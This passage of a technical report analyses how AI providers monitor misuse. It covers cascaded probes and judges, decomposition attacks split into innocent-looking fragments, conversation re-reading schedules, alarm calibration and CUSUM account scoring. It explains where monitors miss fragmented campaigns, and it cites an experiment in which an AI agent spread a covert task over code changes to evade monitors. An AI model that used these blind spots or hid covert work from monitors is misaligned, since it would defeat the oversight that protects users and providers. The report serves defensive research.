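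Error was lowest when the probe sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. A version that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone still had a lower error. The confidence intervals overlapped for most of these comparisons, so the ordering is uncertain. The ordering also depends on Google's error measure, in which a false alarm on an ordinary prompt counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro was a worse second stage than Flash at every cost level.

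In the tests, Google's researchers placed harmful requests in prompts that were mostly computer code and close to a million tokens long. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of them because the harmless text diluted the signal. The probe they selected averages over ten-token windows and takes the highest result. It missed 3%, although it was trained only on short texts. Training on long texts also worked but took 22 times as much compute.

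Attacks spread over several turns were harder to detect. The selected probe missed 26% of them and Flash missed 14%. One of the simpler probes missed 5%, but it flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security. The attacks started innocently and ended with an openly malicious request, which makes them easier to detect than a decomposed task.

The classifier with one retrained layer from Anthropic's 2025 study can also serve as a screen. Cunningham and colleagues placed either the retrained layer or a probe before a full-size classifier and cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy. The retrained layer was generally the more accurate screen, but the probe did best when total monitoring had to use less than 5% of the full-size classifier's compute. However, the attackers had been trying to beat other classifiers, so a screen that reuses the served model's own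 layers might do worse against people attacking it directly.

OpenAI screens for biology and self-harm with small, high-recall classifiers that select by topic. Safety Reasoner then compares the model's output with a detailed list of categories. The classifiers should flag a lesson on how vaccines work as surely as a request for help with a biological weapon, so Safety Reasoner has to tell the two apart.

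OpenAI's 2025 documentation for ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on the web, sorts biological content into three levels. The most serious is help with making weapons, which has no likely legitimate use. The second is practical help with designing, changing or spreading a self-replicating organism, which might serve vaccine research or an attack. The mildest is general scientific explanation. The system-level protections covered all of the product's traffic.

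OpenAI has since added monitors that read activations. According to its documentation for GPT-5.6, released in 2026, it serves two of the models with activation classifiers that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is generating it. The security company NeuralTrust, summarizing that documentation, says the system pauses the reply while a separate check determines whether to resume. The activation classifier is therefore also a screen, working alongside the topic classifier.

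| System | Screen | What it escalates | Second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2026 | Linear probe on all layers | Exchanges that look like weapons-related misuse | Classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, combined with the probe |
| *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* | Probe on one layer | Prompts about which the probe is uncertain | Gemini 2.5 Flash or another language model |
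| Cunningham and colleagues, 2025 | Probe or one retrained layer | Prompts that may seek biological weapons information | Full-size classifier |
| OpenAI | Small topic classifiers | Content in a chosen area, such as biology | Safety Reasoner |

### What happens to fragments

A screen that looks for harm is weakest when a harmful task is split into requests that each look harmless, because the judge never sees the exchanges that the screen passes. How much this matters depends on how often the screen escalates fragments anyway because something in them looks slightly suspicious.

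If a screen escalates each fragment of a 20-fragment campaign with probability 0.1, and the escalations are independent, the chance that at least one fragment reaches the judge is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%, even though the screen misses nine fragments in ten on average.

But the escalations are correlated. The fragments of a campaign come from one person or program, cover related subjects and often share a style. The same screen scores all of them, so if it doesn't react to the subject of one fragment, it probably won't react to the next.

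Suppose instead that half of all campaigns are conspicuous, and that the screen escalates 19% of the fragments in those campaigns and 1% in the rest, so the average is still 10%. At least one fragment then reaches the judge in over 98% of the conspicuous campaigns but only 18% of the others, or 58% overall. In the extreme case, the screen escalates every fragment of one campaign in ten and nothing from the others, so fragments from only 10% of campaigns reach the judge.

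The average escalation rate is easy to estimate from test fragments, but it doesn't determine how many campaigns reach the judge. To measure that, a provider would have to test the screen on whole campaigns and count how many have no requests escalated. Attackers make misses within a campaign more correlated, since someone who notices which requests go through can keep sending that kind.

Escalation also does little to concentrate the harmful fragments. If the screen escalates 5.5% of all exchanges, it sends the judge 5.5 million a day at the reference provider. If it escalates 10% of fragments, the judge receives 200 of the day's 2,000, or one in every 27,500 escalated exchanges, compared with one in 50,000 in the unscreened traffic. That is less than a twofold improvement, whereas a good screen concentrates openly harmful requests by a factor of 15 or more.

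### Why the judge may clear a fragment

The judge will flag a fragment that reaches it only if the fragment looks harmful on its own. Even a highly capable judge has no grounds to flag a single question about how to gain a stranger's trust.

The limit on false positives also makes the second-stage judge clear fragments of a campaign that resemble the harmless exchanges around them. To get from 5.5% escalated to 0.05% flagged, the judge has to clear more than 99% of what it receives. If it flagged every question that could belong to a campaign, the provider would have to refuse or review millions of harmless exchanges a day.

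If the judge flags 5% of the fragments that reach it and the escalation rate is 10%, each fragment has a 0.5% chance of detection. Again assuming independence, the chance of detecting at least one of the campaign's 20 fragments is 9.5%. If the judge flagged half of the fragments it received, that chance would be 64%. The cascade would reach the maximum of 88% only if the judge flagged every fragment it received.

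Parts of the design of Constitutional Classifiers++ are sensible for its purpose but may make misuse spread over many requests harder to detect. Its training lets the probe confidently label text harmless when only later text makes it harmful, and the first fragments of a campaign are text of this kind. Averaging over tokens suppresses brief spikes in the probe's score, which might be the only sign of trouble in an otherwise ordinary question. Cunningham and colleagues didn't measure either effect on fragments, so it is unknown how much they reduce recall.

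The exchange classifier is better suited to fragments within a single conversation, because it reads each reply together with the earlier messages. Once the screen escalates any fragment, the second stage also has access to the ones before it. But even monitors with access to the whole history have trouble flagging misuse at the right time. In the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, the best monitors scored a harmful decomposed conversation higher than a harmless one about 95% of the time. Yet all 17 set-ups did poorly when tested on whether their first flag came after the agent had committed to something harmful and before it had completed the task.

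### Escalating by topic

A provider can get more fragments to the judge by setting the screen's threshold to catch as much as possible about a domain, such as biology, and leaving the judge to assess harm. Splitting a task into innocent questions may remove the signs of bad intent, but the questions are usually still about the same subject. OpenAI's arrangement works this way. It is probably better suited to fragments than a screen trained to recognise attacks, though no published test compares the two on the same campaigns.

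If a topic screen escalates 90% of fragments, 18 of the 20 fragments in an average campaign reach the judge, compared with 2 before. If the judge catches 5% of the fragments it reviews, the chance of detecting the campaign rises from 9.5% to about 60%. The true gain would be smaller, because a judge that clears one fragment is more likely to clear similar ones.

The compute cost depends on how common the topic is. If 2% of traffic concerns biology, the example cascade costs 0.1% + 0.02 × 20%, or 0.5% of serving cost, less than the 1.2% for the harm-based screen that escalates 5.5%. Screening for cyberattacks could cost more. The Google researchers chose to study cyberattacks partly because harmful prompts resemble both ordinary coding requests and legitimate security work. If 30% of traffic were about code and the screen had to escalate all of it, the cost would be 6.1%.

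False alarms would also increase. A judge that flagged one in 110 of those 30 million coding exchanges would produce about 270,000 flags a day, more than five times the 50,000 from the 0.05% system. The real number would be lower, because most coding questions should be easier to clear than the exchanges that a harm-based screen escalates. Still, the people wrongly flagged would mainly be programmers and security staff.

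In its account of GPT-5.6, OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards can create friction for people with harmless requests. It offers them an easy way to retry the prompt on a less capable model, but that model may not be a good substitute for a biologist whose work resembles the misuse being monitored.

Some harms involve requests that share no topic a screen could select. In the example of the scam against the elderly, a fraud screen would find the question about common scams, but to find the questions about trust and empathy, it would have to escalate a large share of all conversations about relationships and work. Topic screens suit fields with a distinct vocabulary, but even there they can miss requests that are part of the misuse but off topic.

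Even when fragments reach the judge, it still evaluates them one at a time. OpenAI's judge assigns each output to a category instead of only flagging or clearing it. OpenAI uses the same categories to select accounts for human review, and it also has automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations. A dual-use answer that is acceptable alone can then count as weak evidence about the account. This fits OpenAI's analysis of biological threats, in which an attacker would have to keep using the model for weeks or months.

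*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) measures a computer security cascade that combines weak evidence before the expensive step. The cascade processed 422,509 log events a day. Simple detectors produced 4,732 signals, and the system merged related signals into 85 alerts for a language model, about one for every 5,000 events. The model kept 22 or 26 of them, depending on the model used. Another 21 rare and severe signals went straight to analysts, who saw 42 to 47 alerts a day, of which two or three were false. The language model's calls cost $0.07 or $0.76 a day, and everything before them cost about $0.0001.

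The judge in that system reads a group of related signals, so no single signal has to be convincing. A misuse monitor could do the same with fragments from one account, or from several if the provider can link them. However, security logs are easier to merge than these fragments because they record which machine and user produced each event. Even so, the recall of one merging method fell from 62% to 58% when some records arrived late and 2% never arrived.

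## Re-reading a conversation as it grows

To recognise a decomposed task, a monitor has to read each fragment together with the ones before it. The simplest way is to give the monitor the whole conversation again after every exchange. It then rereads the first exchange every time the user sends another message, so the total grows with roughly the square of the conversation's length. For n exchanges of L tokens each:

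tokens read = L × (1 + 2 + … + n) = L × n × (n + 1) / 2

If each exchange is 1,000 tokens long, re-reading the whole conversation after every exchange takes 55,000 tokens over 10 exchanges, while reading each exchange once takes 10,000. Over 100 exchanges, the totals are 5.05 million and 100,000.

### Five schedules

Four alternatives use less compute than full re-reading. The monitor can score only the newest exchange, which uses the least compute, but it then cannot detect decomposition. It can store the results of processing earlier text in a key-value cache and process only the new text. It can read a sliding window of the last few exchanges. Finally, it can read the whole conversation, but only after every k exchanges. The table uses a five-exchange window and k = 5.

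| Schedule | Tokens over 10 exchanges | Tokens over 100 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Newest exchange only | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Everything, after every exchange | 55,000 | 5,050,000 |
| Extend a cached reading | 10,000 new, 45,000 cached | 100,000 new, 4,950,000 cached |
| Sliding window | 40,000 | 490,000 |
| Everything, after every fifth exchange | 15,000 | 1,050,000 |

With a sliding window, the compute per exchange stops growing once the conversation is longer than the window, but a five-exchange window can't hold all of a seven-fragment campaign. Re-reading the whole conversation after every fifth exchange cuts the compute for a long conversation to about a fifth, although it still grows quadratically. An alarm can then come up to four exchanges late, and a conversation that stops after four exchanges is never read unless the provider adds a reading at the end.

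The reference provider's 4-billion-parameter monitor has an overhead of 4% if it reads each exchange once. Re-reading the whole conversation at every exchange would raise that to 22% for ten-exchange conversations, assuming the served model keeps its own cache. If the served model also had to reprocess the history each time, serving would take more compute by the same factor and the overhead would return to 4%.

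The average length of a conversation is a poor guide to this cost because long conversations account for most of it. Suppose 95% of the reference provider's conversations have 5 exchanges and the other 5% have 105, which still averages ten. Full re-reading then takes about 29 times as many tokens as a single reading, and 95% of the tokens read are in the long conversations. The overhead is 117% of the cost of serving the model. A provider could therefore re-read short conversations in full and use a cheaper schedule only for the long ones.

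### What a cache saves and what it occupies

Caching works only for text that repeats from the beginning of the prompt. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues, 2026) explains that each cached result depends on all the tokens before it. A model can reuse its cache up to the first token that differs, but must process everything from there on again. A monitor's prompt should therefore start with the fixed policy, continue with the conversation in order and end with the request for a verdict. After the next exchange, only that exchange and the short closing request need processing.

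Companies that sell access to models charge 0.05 to 0.5 times the normal price for cached input tokens. *Silent and Costly* (2026) puts the usual price at about a tenth of normal. At that price, extending a cached reading costs the same as 14,500 uncached tokens over 10 exchanges and 595,000 over 100. Full re-reading costs 3.8 and 8.5 times as much, respectively. A provider that runs its own monitor doesn't pay list prices, but it does pay for the memory that holds the cache and for the computation that relates each new token to all the earlier ones, which caching doesn't remove.

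Caching saves little when the monitor reads a sliding window. Each time the window moves, the oldest exchange drops out and the text right after the policy changes, so the monitor has to process the whole window again. If cached tokens are a tenth of the price, then until the conversation reaches about 41 exchanges, extending a full reading is cheaper per exchange than re-reading a five-exchange window. The full reading also includes the earlier exchanges that the window drops.

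Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Break the Cache*, ran web research agents on four commercial models with and without caching. The best caching strategy for each model cut costs by 41–80% and the time to first token by 6–31%. *Silent and Costly* reports a reduction in delay of up to 80%, evidently a best case. In the web research tests, most of the cost saving came from caching a 10,000-token block of instructions that never changed, and caching the conversation history as well made little difference. With GPT-4o, caching everything increased the time to first token by 8.8%. A monitor with a short policy and a long conversation has the opposite proportions, so these percentages don't apply to it directly.

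The cache takes up far more memory than the text. For each token, every layer of the model stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value of equal length:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × numbers per key × bytes per number

If the reference provider's monitor has 32 layers and stores 1,024 numbers for each key and each value, at two bytes per number, its cache would take about 131,000 bytes per token. A ten-exchange conversation would then need 1.3 gigabytes, although its text would fit in about 40 kilobytes. If each of the day's 10 million conversations stays open for an hour, about 417,000 are open at any time. If those conversations average 5,000 tokens so far, their caches would fill about 273 terabytes, the memory of more than 3,400 chips with 80 gigabytes each.

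Providers can move idle caches to cheaper storage, or delete them and reread the conversation if the user returns. The caches providers offer customers last between five minutes and 24 hours, according to Lumer and colleagues. Deleting early makes sense when few users return, because rereading a ten-exchange conversation once takes only 10,000 tokens.

### What forces a fresh reading

When the policy changes, the monitor must reread every open conversation, because the policy comes first in the prompt. In the example above, rereading takes about 2 billion tokens, or 2% of a day's traffic, so a provider could practically revise the policy every day. Putting the time or a session identifier at the top of the prompt would take far more compute, because no two prompts would begin alike and the monitor could not reuse cached work. Lumer and colleagues put a unique identifier there to disable caching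 for their comparison.

In many chat services, users can also edit an earlier message, which starts a new branch of the conversation from that point. The monitor can reuse its cache up to the edit and read only the new branch. It should keep the abandoned branch on record, because the user has already received the answers in it.

Software that shortens the history causes more re-reading. Agents that work on long tasks often delete old material or replace it with a summary, which is called compaction. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues tested 42 ways of deleting parts of the history, using two coding agents on 100 tasks. Deleting after a delay of two steps lowered the estimated cost in 26 of 42 tests if all input tokens had the same price. With cached tokens at a tenth of the price, it didn't lower the cost in any of them, and it raised the cost significantly in 26. This was partly because the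 agents often fetched deleted material again, which a monitor that only reads wouldn't do. But deletion also breaks the cache, which would affect a monitor too. *Think or Remember* (2026) cites a similar result from Hoy and colleagues, in which rewriting the history at every call reduced input tokens but raised the estimated cost for two models.

When the served model compacts a conversation, a monitor can keep reading the original text until it reaches the longest input it can process. This preserves both the monitor's cache and the early fragments. A summary written to help an agent finish its task may well leave out the details that would reveal a campaign. But even a complete record of one conversation doesn't help with the next one unless the provider keeps some state between them.

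### A small model that rereads the prompts

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a small model can do this re-reading well enough. After each new prompt, the monitor reads all the user's prompts so far and estimates the probability that they serve a harmful goal. It stops the conversation when the probability crosses a threshold. It doesn't read the monitored model's replies, so each reading is shorter.

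The researchers built DecomposedHarm, a dataset of 4,634 tasks for agents, image generators and question-answering systems. Each task has a version split into harmless-looking steps. On GPT-4o, these split versions succeeded 87% of the time on average.

Chen and colleagues report that a small model with a carefully written prompt had a defence success rate of 93%, higher than that of Llama Guard 4 or o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They also report 90% lower cost and 50% lower latency, but don't specify in the abstract which of the two models these savings are relative to. It is more likely to be o3-mini, because reasoning models write much more text before they answer. The savings can't be relative to the same small model reading each prompt only once, since cumulative reading costs more than that.

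The 93% also depends on how the study scores an alarm. Pramod and colleagues count an alarm as a success if it comes at or before the step that makes the harmful goal achievable, so an alarm on the first step gets full credit even if nothing suspicious has happened yet.

Pramod and colleagues reran the prompts from this study on Gemma 4 26B and let the monitor flag at most 10% of harmless conversations. The simplest prompt caught 94% of the harmful ones. Prompts with worked examples could not meet the limit because they gave the top score to 10–31% of harmless conversations.

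Chen and colleagues found that mixing harmless tasks in among the fragments makes the harmful goal harder to recognise, but they report that their monitor remained robust even with many random tasks added. Pramod and colleagues built harder conversations with a harmless request in about half of the gaps between fragments, and recall on Gemma fell by only 1 to 5 percentage points. The added requests have a larger effect on compute, because a seven-fragment conversation grows to about ten exchanges and full re-reading takes 55,000 tokens instead of 28,000. A five-exchange window would hold three or four of the fragments instead of five.

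### How much the earlier messages help

Pramod and colleagues describe any monitor by its view (the part of the conversation it reads), its cadence (the points at which it gives a score) and its scoring function (which turns what it reads into that score). A sliding window restricts the view, and reading after every fifth exchange changes the cadence. A cache changes only the amount of compute used. Their formula for compute adds up the length of the view at every point where the monitor gives a score.

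The monitor also writes output at each of these points, so frequent checks with long reasoning use a lot of compute. Asking for step-by-step reasoning multiplied the number of written tokens by 49 to 80 on Gemma and by 38 to 113 on Qwen3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba. It slightly improved the ranking of conversations on Gemma and slightly worsened it on Qwen.

The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. These include 1,165 conversations with decomposed tasks, about half of them harmful, and the 582 harder versions. Another 1,644 are copies of harmful conversations in which the agent refuses to continue. The remaining 2,828 concern prompt injection, in which hostile instructions reach the agent through something it reads, such as an email. Gemma generated all the agent's replies and nearly all the simulated tool results in the decomposed conversations, so real traffic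 is probably more varied.

Each of nine models monitored the conversations twice, once reading only the agent's latest message and once reading the whole conversation up to that point. Reading the whole conversation raised every model's AUC, by between 0.033 and 0.089. AUC is the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful conversation above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The table gives results for five of the nine models, including recall at a false positive rate of at most 10% per conversation.

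| Monitor model | AUC, latest message | AUC, whole conversation | Recall, latest message | Recall, whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.863 | 0.941 | 69% | 88% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.930 | 0.963 | 84% | 97% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.909 | 0.961 | 81% | 98% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 0.877 | 0.966 | 35% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.935 | 0.968 | 90% | 97% |

On Gemma, the share of missed campaigns fell from 19% to under 3%, though the gains in AUC look small. The comparison probably somewhat overstates the benefit of re-reading, because the single-message monitor didn't receive even the user's latest request, which a monitor that scores whole exchanges would have had.

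For a provider with a fixed budget, the most useful comparison is between the two Qwen3.5 models. The 2-billion-parameter model did better with the whole conversation than the 27-billion-parameter model did with only the latest message. If each model reads once per exchange and only the tokens read are counted, the small model also uses less compute until the conversation reaches 26 exchanges. In the test, though, it reread the whole conversation after every message, including each tool result, which lowers the break-even point to a handful of exchanges unless the monitor uses a cache.

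Giving a monitor more of the history doesn't always help. Pramod and colleagues cite experiments by Hills, Caspary and Stickland in which an AI agent spread a covert task over several code changes. Monitors that were only given more of the history missed the task, but one that tracked the build-up of suspicious changes caught it. The attacker was the agent, which could design its work to look innocent, so the result may not apply to human users.

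### The harm window

Pramod and colleagues measure the timing of a monitor's first flag against a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In one example, a user gets an agent to steal employees' passwords by email. The agent drafts the deceptive email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. The window runs from message 25 to message 68, so a flag at message 14 is early and one at message 71 is late.

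All the monitors timed their flags poorly on decomposed tasks, though some designs did better than others. When Gemma read the whole conversation and judged the user's overall intent, it caught 96% of harmful conversations but could place its first flag inside the window in only 17%. Asking about the agent's latest action instead raised that share to 43%. The best design reached 50%, with one call to pick out suspicious quotations and another to score them without the rest of the conversation. These figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same conversations they used for testing. With thresholds fixed in advance, the shares on Gemma were about 12 percentage points lower on average.

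Prompt injection was much easier to locate. The monitor that judged the latest action placed its first flag inside the window in 95% of those conversations, although the window was typically only two messages long.

Nearly all the misplaced flags on decomposed tasks were early. The researchers inspected 21 of them and found that 18 were on preparatory steps, such as drafting a phishing message or searching for someone's login details. Two were on steps that were already harmful, and one was a plain mistake. If flags up to 16 messages before the window also count, five of the Gemma monitors reach between 70% and 86%. A provider looking for users who misuse its model would probably want the phishing draft flagged. But if a flag automatically ends the conversation, the provider needs to be confident that such preparation leads to harm.

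When the agent refused at the first harmful step, the monitor that judged overall intent flagged 82–99% of the conversations on nine models. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false alarms because the agent does nothing harmful. A provider can still learn something about the user from the attempt, but reviewing each flag takes time after the model has already prevented the harm.

The length of the harm window also limits how rarely a monitor can read, because the monitor can raise an alarm only when it scores the conversation. In the decomposed conversations, the median window lasted ten messages. That is two and a half exchanges if each exchange consists of a request, the agent's statement of what it will do, a tool call and its result. A monitor that reads after every fifth exchange would then miss about half of such windows. If an alarm comes late, the amount of harm depends on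 whether the provider can still withhold an answer.

### Setting the alarm on a running score

False alarms add up over a conversation, so the provider has to set the threshold for the conversation as a whole. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes the CRC Monitor, which does this with a statistical method called conformal risk control (CRC).

The monitor estimates after each step the probability that the conversation is safe, and it raises an alarm the first time this falls below a threshold. To choose the threshold, the provider runs the monitor on n harmless conversations and records the lowest score in each, because a conversation causes a false alarm exactly when its lowest score is below the threshold. It then takes the highest threshold for which:

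(false alarms + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the highest acceptable false positive rate per conversation. The added 1 allows for the chance that the sample makes the monitor look better than it is. With 999 harmless conversations and a limit of 1%, the threshold may cause at most nine false alarms. For a limit of 0.05%, the provider needs at least 1,999 conversations, and with that number it can't allow a single false alarm.

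The guaranteed limit on false alarms holds on average over possible calibration samples. A stricter version holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%, but it sets a more cautious threshold and usually needs more data. Both versions assume that future conversations resemble the calibration sample. A new product feature might break the limit by changing what harmless users ask, but attackers can't, because the limit concerns only harmless users. The limit doesn't guarantee any level of recall. A provider can use Schirmer and colleagues' method to calibrate for recall instead, but then needs labelled harmful conversations that resemble future attacks.

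The CRC Monitor was tested against e-valuator, an earlier method that learns how scores develop in safe and unsafe conversations and accumulates the evidence. The test used conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers from a model, and Llama Guard scored the conversation so far at each turn. According to a newsletter article, *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, at a false alarm limit of 20% the CRC Monitor caught 32% of the harmful conversations and e-valuator caught 54%. The CRC Monitor raised its alarms earlier, after 26% of the conversation on average, compared with 55% for e-valuator. But these averages cover only the conversations that each method caught, so the CRC Monitor may have been earlier partly because it caught the more obvious cases.

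A limit of 20% is also far too loose for real traffic. The quality of the underlying score probably matters more than the choice between the two methods. On a set of single exchanges, the CRC Monitor caught over 99% of the harmful ones at the same limit when it used a small model trained specifically to detect harm as the text unfolds. Neither test used decomposed tasks.

Using one threshold for every step adds almost no compute, but it ignores the length of the conversation. The false positive rate can therefore be 1% over all conversations but much higher among people who hold long ones. Schirmer and colleagues suggest a separate threshold for each step as future work. A provider could also calibrate thresholds separately for short and long conversations, if it has enough harmless examples of both.

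Calibration can't achieve a low false alarm rate if a monitor gives many harmless conversations its top score. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* cites an earlier study of AI agents, PrefixGuard, in which monitors that ranked cases well didn't always give usable first alerts at low false alarm rates. Pramod and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to lower their false alarm limit from 10% to 2% of harmless conversations. They tested three main monitor designs with Gemma on both decomposition and prompt injection, and five of the six combinations had no threshold that met the lower limit.

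## Remembering a user's history in compressed form

An account can stay open for years after a conversation ends. If each of the reference provider's 10 million accounts sends ten exchanges a day for 30 days, each account's history comes to 300,000 tokens. This text is easy to store, at about 1.2 megabytes per account or 12 terabytes in all, but much harder to keep rereading. A monitor that reread the last 30 days at every request would process 300 times as much text as one that reads each exchange once. The 4-billion-parameter monitor's overhead would rise from 4% to 1,200% of the cost of serving the model. With cached tokens at a tenth of the price, the overhead would still be about 124%, and the caches would fill some 390 petabytes.

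Long histories also make monitors less accurate. Transcripts of coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens, and *Classifier Context Rot* (Martin and Roger) found that current frontier models missed dangerous actions more often in longer transcripts. Pramod and colleagues found that reading the whole conversation helped, but a single conversation is usually far shorter than a month of use.

The alternative is to keep a compressed record of each account, update it as the account is used, and give the monitor the record instead of the history.

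### Four kinds of memory

The smallest useful record is a risk score that fades with time. After each exchange, the provider shrinks the old score according to how many days have passed and adds the new exchange's score:

new score = old score × 2^(−days passed / half-life) + score of this exchange

The screen has already scored the exchange, so the update takes almost no compute. But the score doesn't record what the user asked, so twenty steps towards one goal can produce the same score as twenty unrelated questions that each looked slightly odd.

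The half-life is hard to choose because a longer one keeps more evidence of a slow campaign but also more false alarms. If a campaign adds one point a week, its contribution never exceeds 2 points with a half-life of 7 days, but reaches about 6 after twenty weeks with a half-life of 30 days. An account with one harmless flag every two days levels off at about 6 points with the shorter half-life and 22 with the longer one, so the campaign is hard to pick out either way.

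A list of past flags keeps more detail, because the provider records the time, type of harm, score and a pointer to the original text for each flagged exchange. A judge can then distinguish six flags about one toxin from six about unrelated subjects. But the list omits exchanges that weren't flagged. If the screen flags one fragment in ten, the list will contain about two entries from a 20-fragment campaign. At the 5.5% escalation rate of Anthropic's probe, it would also contain about 17 harmless entries from a month's ordinary use.

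The provider can instead store an embedding of every exchange, flagged or not. An embedding is a list of numbers that a small model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a new request arrives, the provider looks up the earlier requests with the closest embeddings. In some of the defences that Sun and colleagues tested, the system retrieved the eight most similar earlier requests and a judge read at most four of them, each cut to 400 characters. The provider has to store the text as well as the embeddings because the judge reads the text.

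Similarity is also an imperfect guide to what belongs together. A question about common scams and a question about expressing empathy may serve the same fraud, but their embeddings needn't be close. (A provider can compare embeddings between accounts too, which is a way of linking them.)

The fourth kind of memory is a written summary of the account's history. After each session, a language model reads the old summary and the new conversation and writes an updated summary. The summary can preserve the purpose of a request and its relation to earlier ones, which a score can't. A monitor that reads only the summary misses whatever the model left out.

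The table gives rough costs for 30 days of history at the reference provider. It assumes 100 bytes per flag, embeddings of 1,024 two-byte numbers from a 300-million-parameter model, and a 1,000-token summary that the 4-billion-parameter monitor rewrites once per conversation.

| Memory | Storage per account | Update cost, as a share of serving cost | What a monitor reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decaying score | 16 bytes | Near zero | One number |
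| List of flags | 1.7 kilobytes | Near zero | A few hundred tokens |
| Embeddings | 0.6 megabytes | 0.3% | The closest earlier requests |
| Written summary | 4 kilobytes | 4.8% | 1,000 tokens |

The summary takes far less storage than the embeddings but much more compute, because a fairly large model has to process everything once. If the monitor also had to process the summary again for every exchange, overhead would rise by another 4 percentage points. Placing the summary before the conversation and caching it would reduce the increase to about 0.8 points. A provider could also give the summary only to the judge, which processes a small share of traffic.

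### Adding up weak evidence with CUSUM

A decaying score adds up suspicion without adjusting for how much an ordinary user would produce. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, makes that adjustment. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954, and factories used it to detect small, lasting changes in a production process.

The method starts from the likelihood ratio of an event, which is how probable the event is if the user is misusing the model, divided by how probable it is if the user is ordinary. By Bayes' rule, each independent event multiplies the odds of misuse by its ratio:

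odds after n events = prior odds × L1 × L2 × … × Ln

If each campaign uses only one account, 1 in 100,000 accounts at the reference provider is misusing the model. A single event that misusers are three times as likely as other users to produce is far too weak to justify an alarm. Ten such events multiply the odds of misuse by 3^10, or 59,049, which brings them to about 0.59 to 1, a probability of 37%. An eleventh would raise the probability to 64%.

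That calculation counts only the suspicious events. Suppose a monitor flags 15% of a misuser's exchanges and 5% of an ordinary user's. Each flag then multiplies the odds of misuse by 3, and each exchange without a flag multiplies them by 0.85/0.95, or about 0.89. A misuser needs about 67 exchanges to collect ten flags, and the 57 exchanges without flags divide the odds by about 570. Together, the 67 exchanges multiply the odds by only about 100, which leaves the probability of misuse near 1 in 1,000.

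Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the provider needs to store only a running total. In this example, the total rises by an average of 0.07 per exchange for a misuser and falls by an average of 0.05 for an ordinary user. After a year of ordinary use at ten exchanges a day, the total would be about −185. If someone then stole the account or the owner turned to fraud, it would take over 2,600 exchanges for the total to return to zero.

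CUSUM avoids this by never letting the total fall below zero:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log L_t), with an alarm when S_t ≥ h

Here S_t is the score after event t, L_t is that event's likelihood ratio and h is the threshold. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which applies the rule to a model's reasoning steps, shows that the score equals the largest total obtainable from any starting point. The provider therefore doesn't have to know when the misuse began or keep the events themselves.

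Raising the threshold, h, reduces false alarms proportionally more than it delays detection. If the ratios are correct and the events independent, an ordinary account causes at most one false alarm per e^h exchanges on average. With h at 11.5, that limit is one per 100,000 exchanges, or up to 1,000 false alarms a day across the reference provider's traffic, and a misuser would take roughly 160 exchanges to reach the threshold. Raising h to 13.8 lowers the limit to 100 false alarms a day and adds about 33 exchanges to the delay.

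Either delay is far too long for a campaign of 20 fragments, which would raise the score by only about 1.4 on average, equivalent to multiplying the odds by four. To reach 11.5 by the last fragment, each fragment would have to be about 1.8 times as likely from a misuser as from an ordinary user, averaged over flagged and unflagged fragments. CUSUM can combine weak signals efficiently, but one short campaign may not provide enough evidence for detection.

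*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses CUSUM within single conversations to detect gradual jailbreaks. A classifier rarely outputs a true likelihood ratio, so the system converts the classifier's risk score to log-odds and subtracts the average for harmless conversations. On average, it raised the alarm 1.1 to 1.2 turns before the model complied, with false positive rates of 6.6–8.0%. Most of the early warning came from another step, which simulates how the conversation might continue, while CUSUM mainly reduced false alarms.

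Their baseline would have to change to work on whole accounts. Subtracting the exact average gives a harmless user's score no tendency to fall, so chance fluctuations carry it higher the longer it runs. This hardly matters in a nine-turn conversation, but over months it would produce many false alarms. Quality-control charts deal with this by subtracting the average plus a margin.

### When the running score goes wrong

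CUSUM's accuracy depends on its likelihood ratios. If each of the ten events in the example was actually twice as likely from a misuser, rather than three times, the odds should have risen by a factor of 1,024 instead of 59,049. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) found a similar sensitivity when using CUSUM to detect the start of a false statement. A version that assumed a standard bell-curve distribution took 41 tokens to react, far longer than the theoretical minimum. A model that learned the pattern from data did much better, but a misuse monitor has few confirmed misusers to learn from.

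The ratios can also go out of date. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists shifts in the prompts, the user population and the model itself as changes that a deployed monitor must handle. If a new product feature makes ordinary users trigger more flags, their scores rise.

According to the same work, events in a stream of interactions depend on one another. Someone who pastes the same document into ten prompts may trigger ten flags for one reason. If each flag alone would triple the odds, treating the ten as independent multiplies the odds by 59,049, when the right factor may be close to 3. A provider can count at most one event per topic and conversation, a crude fix that removes the worst of the error. Estimating how likely each event is given the earlier ones is more exact, but it requires a model of how ordinary users follow up their own questions.

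Shared accounts violate the assumption that one person produced the events. A large office will set off more false alarms than an individual simply because it sends more traffic. Colleagues' ordinary work also hides misuse by lowering the score. With the rates above, the score tends to fall whenever the misuser sends less than about 42% of the account's exchanges.

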